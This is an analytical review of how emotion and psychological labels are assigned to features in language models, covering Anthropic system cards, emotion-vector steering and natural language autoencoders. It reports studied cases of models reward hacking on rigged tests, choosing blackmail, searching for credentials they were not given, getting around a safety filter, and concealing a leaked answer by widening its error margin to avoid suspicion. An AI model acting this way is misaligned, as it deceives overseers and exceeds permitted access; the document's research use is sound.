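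These scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.93 to 0.99 in the table above, because they come from texts other than Keeman's vignettes. But they weaken Keeman's claim that models encode emotional meaning and not merely lexical features, since a probe could be responding to a wide range of words typical of grief. Barenholtz has published code that runs the same comparison on any labeled set of texts, and Keeman's vignettes are public, so it would be easy to test them this way.

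The objection is limited because language models did better than static vectors in several of Barenholtz's comparisons, and because averaged vectors can't test cases like Anthropic's Tylenol prompts, where only the dose changes.

### Copying activations and removing layers

Probes can show that activations contain information, but not whether the model uses it. Keeman therefore tried activation patching, which copies activations from the model's run on one text into its run on another, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-2's neurons. At the best layer, patches from keyword texts into vignettes succeeded in 7 of 8 pairs with the same emotion and in all 17 pairs with different emotions. Keeman concludes that the patches carry a general signal that a text is emotional, and that the model then identifies the emotion from the vignette.

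This depends on what counts as success, which the paper treats inconsistently. It defines success as a shift toward the emotion of the source text. By that definition, a successful patch from a rage text moved the model's answer to a grief vignette toward "rage", so the patch carried a particular emotion. But Keeman's interpretation requires the model to have answered "grief". The patches also replaced activations just before the answer, where the patched-in activations may already have contained the answer itself. Patching from neutral texts would be a useful control, because if those patches helped just as much, the signal would be unrelated to emotion.

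Keeman also switched off parts of the models one at a time. In the small instruction-tuned Llama, removing the attention component of one layer lowered accuracy by 52.5 percent on the keyword texts and 91.7 percent on the vignettes. Twelve of the 16 attention layers were critical for the vignettes, meaning that removing any one of them lowered accuracy by more than 20 percent, but only one was critical for the keyword texts. This difference could arise because emotion words provide a shortcut or because the vignettes are harder. In the larger models, few or no layers were critical for either set of texts.

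### A larger set of vignettes

In April 2026 Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, released 480 texts for further tests:

| Texts | Number |
|---|---|
| Vignettes with strong emotion, in six settings | 192 |
| Neutral versions of the same scenes | 192 |
| Vignettes with milder emotion | 48 |
| Vivid texts without emotion | 48 |

In one rage vignette, a man discovers that his brother has emptied the daughter's college fund. The neutral version has the same people, papers and phone, but the fund has grown and the brother only co-signed the account. The neutral version is much more similar to the rage vignette than a random passage would be, so it would work well as a negative example for testing a feature labeled "anger".

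The pairs still differ in more than emotion. The man has "thrown" the papers in the rage version and "sorted" them in the neutral one. The rage version also ends in short sentences about picking up the phone and putting it down, while the neutral one ends in one long sentence. A probe could learn such differences if they recur across the 192 pairs.

Keeman scored the texts with a standard sentiment word list. The test statistic in the paper implies that the emotional text scored more negative in about 69 percent of random pairs of an emotional and a neutral text. None of the strongly positive or negative words in the texts named an emotion, but they included "death", "died" and "wrong". The ban on emotion words therefore worked, but the remaining words still gave some information about which texts were emotional.

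A classifier trained on Reddit comments also rated the vignettes as more emotional than the neutral texts, but it identified the right emotion in only 5.2 percent of the vignettes, compared with 82.5 percent of texts with emotion words. Some errors were unavoidable because the classifier had seven categories and the vignettes cover eight emotions.

No outside researcher appears to have repeated the original result. Keido Labs, Keeman's own lab, lists a follow-up, and a version with vignettes by several clinicians is only planned. Hollowell (2026) independently studied a related question in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, extracting 171 emotion directions from Gemma-2-27B. When a document contained a direction's own emotion word, the direction's highest activation fell on that word only 6.1 percent of the time. This is evidence against the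 directions being simple word detectors, but at least 52 percent of them peaked on tokens that don't express a concept, so the peaks are a poor guide to what the directions represent.

### Features that make a model write about emotions

A feature can also get an emotion label because of what it makes a model write. Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, published a catalog of such features in May for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They call a feature a naming-gate if the emotion's own words are at the top of the list of tokens it promotes. They rank the tokens with the logit lens, as Arad and colleagues did. For the first 12 emotions, the researchers then steered each model with the candidate features and had five language models choose which emotion each resulting text expressed. At least three had to agree. The Llama features fell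 into three types:

| Type | Label | Tokens the feature promotes | Texts judged to express the emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | embarrassment | "embarrassment", "shame", "humiliation" | 4 of 5 |
| Atmospheric | awe | "atmospheric", "feeling", "impact" | 3 of 3 |
| Suffix | horror | "-lessly", "-fully", "-fulness" | 7 of 7 |

Seven of these 12 features were lexical, two were atmospheric, two were based on suffixes, and one was mixed. The atmospheric and suffix features don't promote the emotion's words, so they don't meet Presa and de Oliveira's definition of a naming-gate. The researchers include them because steering still produced the emotion. They suggest that the suffixes lead the model to words like "relentlessly" and "fearfully". But the feature for satisfaction also promotes "-fully", so the suffixes alone can't explain why one feature produces horror and the other contentment.

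Some of the Gemma features seem to do more than promote a word. Steering with one of them produced texts that the judges accepted as primarily expressing anxiety in 8 of 12 judgments. Gemma's texts never named anxiety explicitly in a count of standard emotion words, while Llama's did. These results support the label "anxiety" better than a list of promoted words would, but only as a description of what the feature makes Gemma write.

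### Four features that could all be called "confusion"

Presa and de Oliveira had first looked for emotion features by checking which ones were most active on scenes written for each emotion. Three of the features they found this way turned out to promote words for situations:

- **Boredom:** "wait", "waiting", "patience"
- **Excitement:** "festival", "concert", "camping"
- **Confusion:** "street", "city", "sidewalk"

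They wrote only five scenes per emotion, so a setting that recurred in two or three of them could easily be mistaken for the emotion. Keeman's three settings per emotion are meant to prevent this.

Steering with the supposed confusion feature made Llama write about people lost in cities, and the judges never chose "confusion". The researchers at first concluded that Llama's training on human feedback had blocked the emotion. They later searched by promoted words and found a different feature that did produce it. Along the way, two unrelated features also led the judges to choose "confusion", so four features could have received the same label:

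| What the feature promotes | Why it could be labeled "confusion" |
|---|---|
| "clarify", "misconception", "confusion" | it promotes the word, and the judges chose "confusion" for 3 of 3 texts |
| "street", "city", "sidewalk" | it was the most active feature on scenes about confusion |
| "vase", "beauty" | with strong steering, the judges chose "confusion" for 3 of 3 texts |
| nothing in particular (a randomly chosen control) | steering made the text incoherent, and the judges chose "confusion" for 6 of 7 texts |

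The last two rows also weaken the evidence for the first. The judges tended to call incoherent text confused, and the researchers steered the first feature at a strength of 14, the same strength at which the "beauty" feature produced "confusion". The words that the first feature promotes are therefore better evidence for its label than the judges' unanimous verdict.

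## "Panic" and "anxiety" features in Anthropic's system cards

AI companies often release a model with a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards also include an assessment of the model's welfare, in case it has any. The assessment in the February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 included a feature "representing panic and anxiety". A wrong label can do more harm there than in a public catalog of features, because readers may take it as evidence that the model suffers.

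### Writing 48 instead of 24

The feature was active during what Anthropic calls answer thrashing, in which a model wavers between two answers, often in language that sounds distressed. In one example from training, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle as 24 and then wrote 48. It wrote that it kept writing 48 by accident, switched to capital letters and blamed a demon. Its final solution derived 24 and then gave the answer as 48.

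The likely cause was a wrong answer key in the training data, which meant that training had rewarded the model for writing 48. Anthropic used an attribution graph, which maps how features contribute to an output, and traced the wrong answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. A version of Opus trained to describe activations in words also produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48" for a token in the problem.

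A plain label, "say 48", therefore explains why the wrong number kept coming back. The emotional labels belong to other features that were active at the same time:

| Feature | When it was active |
|---|---|
| panic and anxiety | during thrashing, and in many long chains of thought with no expressed distress |
| self-deprecating remarks about errors, usually slips in speech or typing | in many thrashing transcripts |
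| frustration | in some thrashing transcripts, and in others where the model was stuck |

The label about self-deprecating remarks fits the triangle transcript almost literally, because the model keeps apologizing for writing the wrong number. The "frustration" label is more doubtful. In Anthropic's example, the model tries to evaluate an integral, ends up with I = I, writes "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!" and then calls the result amazing. "Being stuck on a problem" would describe this passage at least as well.

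### Where the "panic and anxiety" label came from

Anthropic doesn't specify who or what wrote the labels. The researchers trained an SAE on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model. They also listed concepts, including deception and distress, and used an automated pipeline to build pairs of contrasting texts for each one, which helped them find matching features.

The researchers may have found the panic feature through this search, in which case they were already looking for distress. A search with contrasting texts can find a feature that responds mainly to distress words, just as many "reasoning" features turned out to respond mainly to words associated with reasoning. The researchers may instead have noticed the feature while checking which features were active during thrashing. A person or a model must then have named it afterwards, and a label written that way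 can be too broad.

Anthropic shows the passages that most strongly activate each feature and the tokens it most promotes. It does not report testing these features on texts without emotion words or steering with them. It noticed that the panic feature was active in many transcripts with no sign of distress, which is evidence against a label like "the word 'panic'". The model could have been in a hidden state of panic, or the feature could respond to something more ordinary, such as long reasoning that isn't making progress.

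The published rates suggest that thrashing accounts for only a small part of the feature's activity. Anthropic estimates that the feature was active for relevant reasons in about 0.5 percent of training episodes. In April, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company estimated that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01 percent of transcripts, about 70 percent less often than in Opus 4.6. The rate for Opus 4.6 would then be about 0.01 / 0.3 ≈ 0.03 percent. Even if the feature was active every time Opus thrashed, thrashing would make up only about

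0.03 / 0.5 ≈ 6 percent

of the episodes in which it was active. These are rough estimates, but they show that most of the evidence about the label lies outside the transcripts that made it newsworthy. Researchers could compare equally long chains of thought in which the model was and wasn't making progress. If the feature was much more active when the model was stuck, "lack of progress" would be a serious rival to "panic".

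Anthropic cautiously calls the features "suggestive of internal representations of emotion" in one place, and elsewhere just refers to features for negative emotions. It doesn't say in either place that Opus was panicking. A model can represent panic without panicking, for example while reading a novel, and Anthropic says it is uncertain whether the idea of welfare applies to Claude at all. But a reader who finds the label in a welfare assessment could easily think it describes the model's own state.

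Anthropic also interviewed three instances of Opus 4.6 about their welfare. The answers described thrashing as an unusually plausible source of bad experience, because something outside the model's reasoning overrides what it has worked out. Before two of the interviews, Anthropic shared drafts of the card, its constitution for Claude, or both. The answers may therefore have drawn on Anthropic's account of thrashing, so they aren't independent support for the label.

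### A "deception" label that pointed to the wrong cause

Elsewhere in the Opus card, Anthropic investigated a psychological label much more thoroughly. The researchers gave the model a faulty tool that returned 492 for a math problem whose answer was 491. Opus told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers checked whether the model had meant to deceive.

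The attribution graph suggested a simpler explanation that doesn't require an intention to deceive. Opus had worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. A feature for numbers ending in 91 then outweighed one for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's result.

However, the deception features became active after the model wrote 491. The researchers also had the model write the user's next message, which produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" They concluded that Opus recognized the discrepancy afterwards and represented its own answer as misleading. The label may therefore have been right about what the feature represented but wrong as an explanation of why the model gave the false report. The label "a false statement" might have been enough.

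The panic feature never received a comparable analysis. It could have been active because the model had just written "I keep writing 48", or because of whatever made it write that. Checking whether the feature became active before or after the first outburst would help distinguish these explanations.

### Choosing the emotion before finding the direction

On April 2, two months after the Opus card, Sofroniew and colleagues published a study of emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built the vectors from stories about 171 emotions they had chosen, ignoring the first 49 tokens of each story because the emotion might not yet be apparent. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text, to keep unrelated differences out of the vectors.

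This reverses the usual order for an SAE feature. The risks are different as well:

| | What comes first | What comes second | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature labeled afterwards | a direction | a label such as "anxiety" | the label fits the passages but covers too much |
| SAE feature found by a search | a concept such as "distress" | the features that best separate contrasting texts | the feature responds only to the words that differ |
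| Emotion vector | a word such as "desperate" | the average direction for stories about it | the direction includes other things the stories share, such as deadlines |

Choosing the word first prevents researchers from picking whichever name best fits the results. But it also guarantees a vector for each of the 171 words on the list, whatever those words are. Evidence that the "desperate" vector represents desperation therefore has to come from where the vector is active and what it does, rather than from its existence.

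The arrangement of the emotion vectors adds little. The main dimension along which they differ correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and the second correlates at 0.66 with ratings of their intensity. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising and expect that a simple model of word meaning might show a similar structure.

### Cheating without sounding desperate

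Steering gave stronger evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Sonnet to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time, it would choose it 77 percent of the time with "blissful" steering and 15 percent with "hostile" steering.

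Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering closely matched the original relationship between the vector's activation and the model's preferences (a correlation of 0.85). The vectors therefore influence the model's choices, but they might do this by making an activity sound more pleasant, so the result doesn't show that the model enjoyed anything.

The researchers also gave Sonnet seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could report this or exploit a flaw in the tests (reward hacking). When the researchers moved from suppressing "desperate" to amplifying it, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5 percent to about 70 percent. Doing the same with "calm" lowered the rate from about 65 percent to about 10 percent.

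In one task, the model had to sum a long list of numbers faster than Python could. The tests happened to use evenly spaced numbers, so a shortcut formula would pass them. With "desperate" amplified, Sonnet wrote a function that checked only ten numbers before applying the formula to the whole list. Its reasoning sounded composed throughout, with no clear sign of emotion.

The model's behavior changed while its vocabulary stayed ordinary, which is good evidence that the vector does more than promote desperate words. Suppressing "calm" also made the model cheat, but with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

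Steering with either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effects don't divide simply into those of good and bad feelings. A small amount of "angry" made blackmail more common, but a large amount made the model expose the executive's affair to the entire company, which left it without leverage. Suppressing "nervous" also increased blackmail, apparently because the model had fewer moral reservations. Some of these effects are fairly predictable from the emotions' names, but it would have been easy to make up a psychological explanation for the opposite results too.

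### Features, vectors and written descriptions together

Five days after the emotion study, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which combined SAE features, emotion vectors and written descriptions of activations in one assessment. A version of the model, called an activation verbalizer, wrote the descriptions. Anthropic warned that the verbalizer can invent details, but considered a concept well supported if it appeared consistently in the descriptions, especially at several tokens.

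The company also used features to look for problems during training. It flagged transcripts in which the activity of a relevant feature, such as one for deception or distress, was in the top 1 percent compared with a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts, and the pipeline removed those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. Researchers reviewed the most concerning of the rest.

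This pipeline is a sensible way to find problems, but it is a poor test of whether the labels are accurate. Suppose a "guilt" feature is active in 1,000 transcripts, and in 990 of them the model is reading about someone else's guilt. The pipeline would discard those 990, and all the published examples would come from the other ten.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a bug left Mythos Preview without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it did so, and Anthropic concluded that the model represented ignoring the missing permission as morally wrong. But emptying the files was a valid solution to the task, and the idea of moral wrongness seems to come mainly from the label. A feature for workarounds might have been active in the same place.

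In another case, the verbalizer's descriptions helped correct such a reading. A safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from putting a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model then planned to leave a place for the user to add it later. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, even though the text mentioned neither. The descriptions suggested that the model considered its plan legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked getting around a check but did not show that the model thought this was wrong.

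Steering helped to distinguish a concept from a motive. In one case, Mythos Preview searched for login credentials it had not been given, and a feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching, and the model carried on with the task by ordinary means. Amplifying the feature also reduced the searching, but the model often called the task unsafe and refused. If the feature had been an urge to do risky things, amplifying it should have made the search more likely. The result better fits a representation of danger, although moderate amplification did increase misconduct in some other cases.

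In its welfare assessment, Anthropic also considered a literal reading of such labels. It asked Mythos Preview 450 questions about the model's circumstances, such as how it felt about a conversation ending. In one answer, about not wanting to perform contentment, features labeled "fake smiles" and "hidden struggle" were active. Anthropic noted that the features might reflect only what the text was about, though the labels alone might suggest that the model was hiding its misery.

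The emotion vectors and a judge model's ratings of the same answers agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.46. At the highest correlation, one measure accounts for about 21 percent of the variation in the other (0.46² ≈ 0.21). When the vectors indicated more negative emotion than the judge's ratings did, it was often because the model was describing an emotion without expressing it. This could be a sign of hidden feeling, but the same pattern would appear if the vectors simply responded to the subject of emotion.

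### Thrashing measured with emotion vectors

The researchers used the new vectors to re-examine answer thrashing. Averaged over 40 examples from Mythos Preview, "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose when the model first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and fell when it recovered. "Safe", "content" and "calm" did the reverse.

The timing fits an emotional episode, but the model was also writing angry text at the time, and the tone of that text could have activated the vectors. Researchers could replace the outbursts with neutral sentences such as "I wrote 48 again" and have the model read the edited transcripts. If activation stayed high, the repeated failure would be enough to cause it.

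The three vectors that Anthropic singles out also don't include panic or anxiety. The February and April results come from different models and different methods, so they don't contradict each other. But "panic" and "stubborn" suggest quite different states, so either name may be wrong for what happens during thrashing.

Anthropic also no longer attributed all thrashing to wrong answer keys. Mythos Preview thrashed over variable names in code too, which suggested that any memorized sequence could cause it.

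In another transcript, a broken tool returned nothing, and Mythos Preview tried 847 times to get a result from it. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose gradually over the attempts. The model also wrote code comments such as "# Desperate hack…", so a detector for the word "desperate" would have responded too. This makes it hard to separate what the vector measures from the words in the transcript.

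A failed proof gives better evidence, because the activation of the "desperate" vector followed the model's progress on the problem. The model was trying to prove an inequality that had no proof. The activation rose as attempts failed, fell when the model settled for a trivial special case, and briefly rose again when the model doubted that this would work. This pattern is consistent with a vector for either desperation or running out of options.

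### Do the vectors track emotions or situations?

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that the model responds to features of its circumstances, such as whether anyone is watching or whether an action can be undone, and that the emotion vectors pick up only the part that people tend to describe in emotional terms. Stories about desperate people are usually also about people with few options and little time, so a vector averaged over such stories would include the situation along with the feeling.

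Some of the best evidence for this comes from experiments on destructive actions. Anthropic took coding sessions in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview had, for example, deleted files that nobody had asked it to delete. The researchers cut each session off just before the destructive step and let the model continue:

| Steering toward | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
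| "peaceful", "relaxed" | less | more |
| "frustration", "paranoia" | more | fewer |
| "perfectionist", "cautious", "analytical" | more | fewer |

Anthropic found the effect of the positive emotions somewhat unexpected and suggested that negative emotions make the model stop and think. Peiris notes that perfectionism is a personality trait and paranoia is an emotional state, yet steering with either had the same effect. Steering with either may simply move the model into situations where people are careful.

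This is a reasonable argument against treating the effect as specific to emotions. Peiris also sees a conflict with the results on reward hacking, where desperation makes misconduct more likely. But different negative emotions can have different effects in people too. A desperate person may cut corners, while a suspicious one checks everything twice. Peiris replies that allowing each emotion its own effects makes the emotional explanation hard to refute. The alternative is also hard to refute, since it is easy to think of a suitable situation for any result.

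Two of Peiris's other arguments are weaker. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors became more active at the end of the failed proof although the proof was wrong, which Peiris considers odd if the vectors track emotions. But people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong. Peiris also writes that steering with "desperate" changed the model's tone but not its behavior. In the coding task, however, Sofroniew and colleagues found that it made the model cheat more without changing its tone.

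### The proposed experiment

Peiris proposes a test on two episodes in which Mythos Preview covered up what it had done. In one, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task in a database it was not supposed to read. It submitted the number but widened the margin of error, reasoning that the result should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active, and the verbalizer described an attempt to cheat without getting caught. Anthropic did not report emotion vectors for either episode.

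If the emotion vectors were flat while the other features were highly active, the vectors would be missing something important. A company that watched only for desperation could then fail to notice calm, deliberate concealment. Peiris suggests two further checks:

- **Direction:** comparing the concealment features with the emotion vectors. The emotion vectors closest to "unsafe and risky code" had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.13, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap.
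- **Timing:** checking whether features for reward hacking become active before the "desperate" vector does. If they do, desperation may be a by-product of the situation and not the cause of the cheating.

These are useful tests of emotion-based monitoring, but they probably wouldn't show what the vectors represent. If the emotion vectors stayed flat during a cover-up, the model could be concealing something without any emotion, and if they were active, they could still just be tracking the situation. Peiris expects functional emotions to persist from the wrongdoing to the cover-up, but Sofroniew and colleagues describe their vectors as mostly local, so a sudden change would fit their account.

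A more direct test would separate the feeling from the situation in the stories themselves:

| | The character is desperate | The character is calm |
|---|---|---|
| No good options left | active on both accounts | active only if the vector tracks the situation |
| Plenty of good options | active only if the vector tracks the emotion | inactive on both accounts |

The existing method could easily produce such stories. Researchers could also build one vector for the emotion and another for the lack of options, and test which makes the model cheat. If both did, the disagreement would be about how much each contributes.

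### What emotions do besides change the output

Goldenberg and Gross accept that Sonnet's vectors do part of what emotions do for people, since the vectors seem to track what is significant about a conversation. Their main objection is that the vectors change the output in the same way as any other information in the context, without reorganizing the model's processing.

They compare a language model to a crowd facing a threat. The crowd's attention narrows and its decisions speed up for as long as the threat lasts, even though no single brain contains the crowd's fear. They would accept a similar pattern in a language model as fear, without requiring a body, facial expressions or even conscious feeling.

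Their argument concerns Sonnet 4.5, and the experiments on Mythos Preview partly answer it. Steering with emotion vectors changed how much the model deliberated before acting, so it affected the process as well as the final output. The vectors also stayed high throughout an episode of thrashing and then subsided, roughly as an emotion would. Neither result is decisive, because steering with "perfectionist" also affected deliberation, and the angry text could explain why the vectors stayed high.

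Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, raises a related problem about valence, the pleasant or unpleasant quality of a mental state. Experiments can find something in a model that affects its behavior without showing that it functions as a good or bad feeling. It could instead be a preference, a value judgment, part of a role the model is playing, or a representation of how someone else feels. Williams argues that existing studies, including the one on Sonnet, don't separate these possibilities well enough and leave key aspects of valence untested.

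In a study that Williams examines, Ren and colleagues (2026) inserted transcripts of two conversations into a model's context as if it had taken part in both, and asked which one had made it happier. A model could answer by judging which conversation an assistant ought to enjoy. The emotion vectors are ambiguous in a similar way, because Sonnet uses the same ones for itself, its users and characters in stories. When the "outraged" vector is active during thrashing, the model may be representing an outraged assistant much as it would represent an outraged character in a novel.

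Anthropic gives similar warnings in the Mythos Preview card and doesn't treat the vectors as evidence for or against subjective experience. It has still found signs of negative emotion useful, because they sometimes led it to badly designed training tasks that it could then fix. Describing the model as "stuck" would work as well for this purpose as describing it as "desperate".

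## Descriptions written from the activations themselves

The activation verbalizer that wrote the descriptions in the Mythos Preview card takes one activation vector at a time as input, not example passages, so a few passages that happen to share both a word and a feeling can't mislead it directly. But it has to learn which words go with which vectors, and that learning could bias it toward psychological words.

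### Asking a model what a direction means

The simplest version needs no training. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, prompted Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X" and replaced the activation at "X" with a feature's direction, multiplied by a scale factor. The model then answered as if the direction were a word. Its answers contradicted each other when the scale was low and became too general to be useful when it was high.

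Because the prompt asks for a meaning, the model tends to give one even when the feature responds to a particular word. One feature was most active on "compile" and only weakly on a few synonyms. Neuronpedia's label named the word, while Gemma described its meaning. Another feature was active only on words starting with "Char", and Gemma's answers were about gifts (apparently from "charity") and beautiful or charming things. The invented "worried" feature would probably get a description of anxiety.

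A different prompt, which asks the model to repeat "X" four times, partly solved the problem and helped recover "Char". The same direction can therefore get a label about meaning or spelling, depending on the prompt.

The researchers also compared 100 pairs of labels that a judge model had found to disagree. In 33 pairs, only Gemma's label was right, and in 9, only Neuronpedia's was. When they were stricter about accepting a broader meaning in place of a word, the counts were 20 and 21. Neuronpedia's labels came from GPT-3.5, which was a weak explainer even when it wrote them.

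### Learning from existing labels

Training makes these answers more dependable, but it requires correct answers to train on. *SAEVerbalizer* uses labels from Neuronpedia. It adds a feature's direction to the activations of a short, fixed prompt inside a Gemma 3 model and trains the later layers to write the feature's label. It uses up to 48,000 labels per SAE, after a judge model has discarded those that are vague or poorly supported by the passages. The trained model can then label new features from their directions alone.

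A judge found that 52 percent of the best version's new labels agreed with Neuronpedia's on ordinary test features, compared with 27 percent in a late layer of the same model. The model responds to the direction it receives, since adding several directions at once produces a label that combines their meanings.

The training labels are summaries of passages, although the paper presents its method as an advance over such labels. If Neuronpedia's explainer often wrote "anxiety" for features that respond only to "worried", the new model would learn to do the same, and this would raise its agreement score. The researchers acknowledge that agreement with Neuronpedia doesn't establish that a label is correct.

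A trained explainer can write better labels than the ones it was trained on. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained explainers on Neuronpedia labels for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's labels for its own features averaged a simulation score of 0.45, compared with 0.43 for the Neuronpedia labels. When the researchers audited apparent mistakes, they attributed 43.5 percent to poor original labels and 27 percent to the trained explainer.

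A trained explainer can write better labels than some of those it was trained on, because training on many labels averages out random errors. Suppose ten similar features respond to words for worry, and nine have good labels while the tenth has a label about sheep. The explainer will probably write a good label for all ten. If all ten labels contain the same mistake, the explainer will probably repeat it.

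The simulation score may not reveal such a shared mistake either, because Li and colleagues trained the scorer on Neuronpedia labels too. If those labels regularly used "anxiety" for features active only on "worried", the scorer could learn to predict activity only on "worried" when given the label "anxiety". The inaccurate label would then get a high score.

### Turning an activation into text and back

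Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train an explainer without labels for features. Their method, which Anthropic published in May, uses two modified copies of the subject model:

1. The researchers record an activation h at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the model.
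2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of four or five short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close estimate, and adjusts the reconstructor to make its estimates closer.

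The two copies together form a natural language autoencoder (NLA). It uses English text where an SAE uses a list of feature activations. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

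This goal doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the verbalizer's text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on examples. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets cut off at random points and lists the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During later training, a penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from this way of writing.

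To get the summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude what the model must be "thinking about". They write that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases. They used mostly ordinary documents for the warm start, hoping that Claude would speculate less about a model's thoughts with these than with assistant conversations.

Although the prompt uses the phrase "thinking about", its suggestions are mostly about text, such as unclosed parentheses, unfinished lists, genre and tone, and include no category for emotions or motives. In the sample summary, Claude notes that "Jos" has to continue as "Joseon Dynasty". The warm start therefore seems more likely to teach the vocabulary of grammar and genre than psychological words. When a description later mentions a belief or a motive, the idea may come from the activation, or from what the verbalizer,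 itself a copy of Claude, already associates with that kind of situation.

### How false descriptions can rebuild an activation

Suppose the verbalizer wrote "the model is hiding its fear" for every activation at the word "worried" and for no others. The reconstructor learns from the verbalizer's descriptions, so it would learn to turn that sentence into the typical activation at "worried". Reconstruction would be good even if the model were not hiding any fear.

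*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives a similar example. A description might mention words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the activation. In that case, the claim about the model's decision adds nothing to the reconstruction, and nothing in training would remove or correct it. If the claim does improve the reconstruction, training rewards it whether or not it is true.

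Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to use the ordinary meaning of the words rather than an arbitrary code. The test doesn't rule out a misleading description whose meaning is close to the right one, because a sentence about anxiety would identify an anxious passage equally well in French or English.

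An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows how far truth and reconstruction can diverge. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had a normal warm start. For the other, they told Claude to write only false statements related to the text. Afterwards, Claude judged whether the claims in each NLA's descriptions were true of the text:

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after full training | True claims after full training |
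|---|---|---|---|
| normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| deliberately false summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99 percent of its claims were false. Even with the normal warm start, the share of true claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent during the later training.

Part of the explanation is that Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. In these small models, most of the FVE seems to come from a largely lexical part of the description, so the rest can be wrong without lowering it much.

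The same researchers tested whether training removes irrelevant ideas by having Claude express a love of Carthage in every summary. After 200 of 780 training steps, only 0.6 percent of the verbalizer's descriptions still mentioned the city. This probably happened because the descriptions had a length limit, and praise for Carthage took up space without helping to identify the activation.

This is somewhat reassuring, because training can remove vocabulary unrelated to the text. But "anxiety" would be harder to remove than Carthage, because if the verbalizer used it mainly for passages containing "worried", the word would help the reconstructor, and training might keep it. A follow-up experiment could train one NLA on psychological summaries and another on lexical summaries of the same snippets, then check whether their vocabularies converge.

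### "This feels like a constructed scenario"

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, similar to the blackmail test used on Sonnet 4.5, Opus had the chance to blackmail an engineer named Kyle who was having an affair. Opus did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But one of the verbalizer's descriptions read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

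Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as a sign that Opus believed it was being tested. Nobody can observe such a belief directly, so they checked whether these descriptions became more common when the belief should be stronger. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a grader read the descriptions for those tokens. If any description referred to a test or a benchmark, they counted the transcript as aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent.

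| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare tests with real use | more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 tests, compared with 4% for internal coding sessions |
| Steer the model toward or away from the idea of being tested | the rate rose or fell as expected on all six tests |
| Rewrite test prompts to be more realistic | the rate was lower or unchanged on all eleven tests, though some differences were within noise |

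On seven of the ten tests in the first row, the model never mentioned in its own writing that it was being tested. Together, the checks are good evidence that the activations contain information about whether a text comes from a test and that the verbalizer can express it.

The plainer description "this text looks like a test" would fit the same evidence. Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would pass all three checks. Tests look more artificial than real conversations, and rewriting them realistically makes them look less artificial. The steering vector came from comparing a prompt that announces a test with one that doesn't, so it could add either the topic of testing or the belief that the model is being tested.

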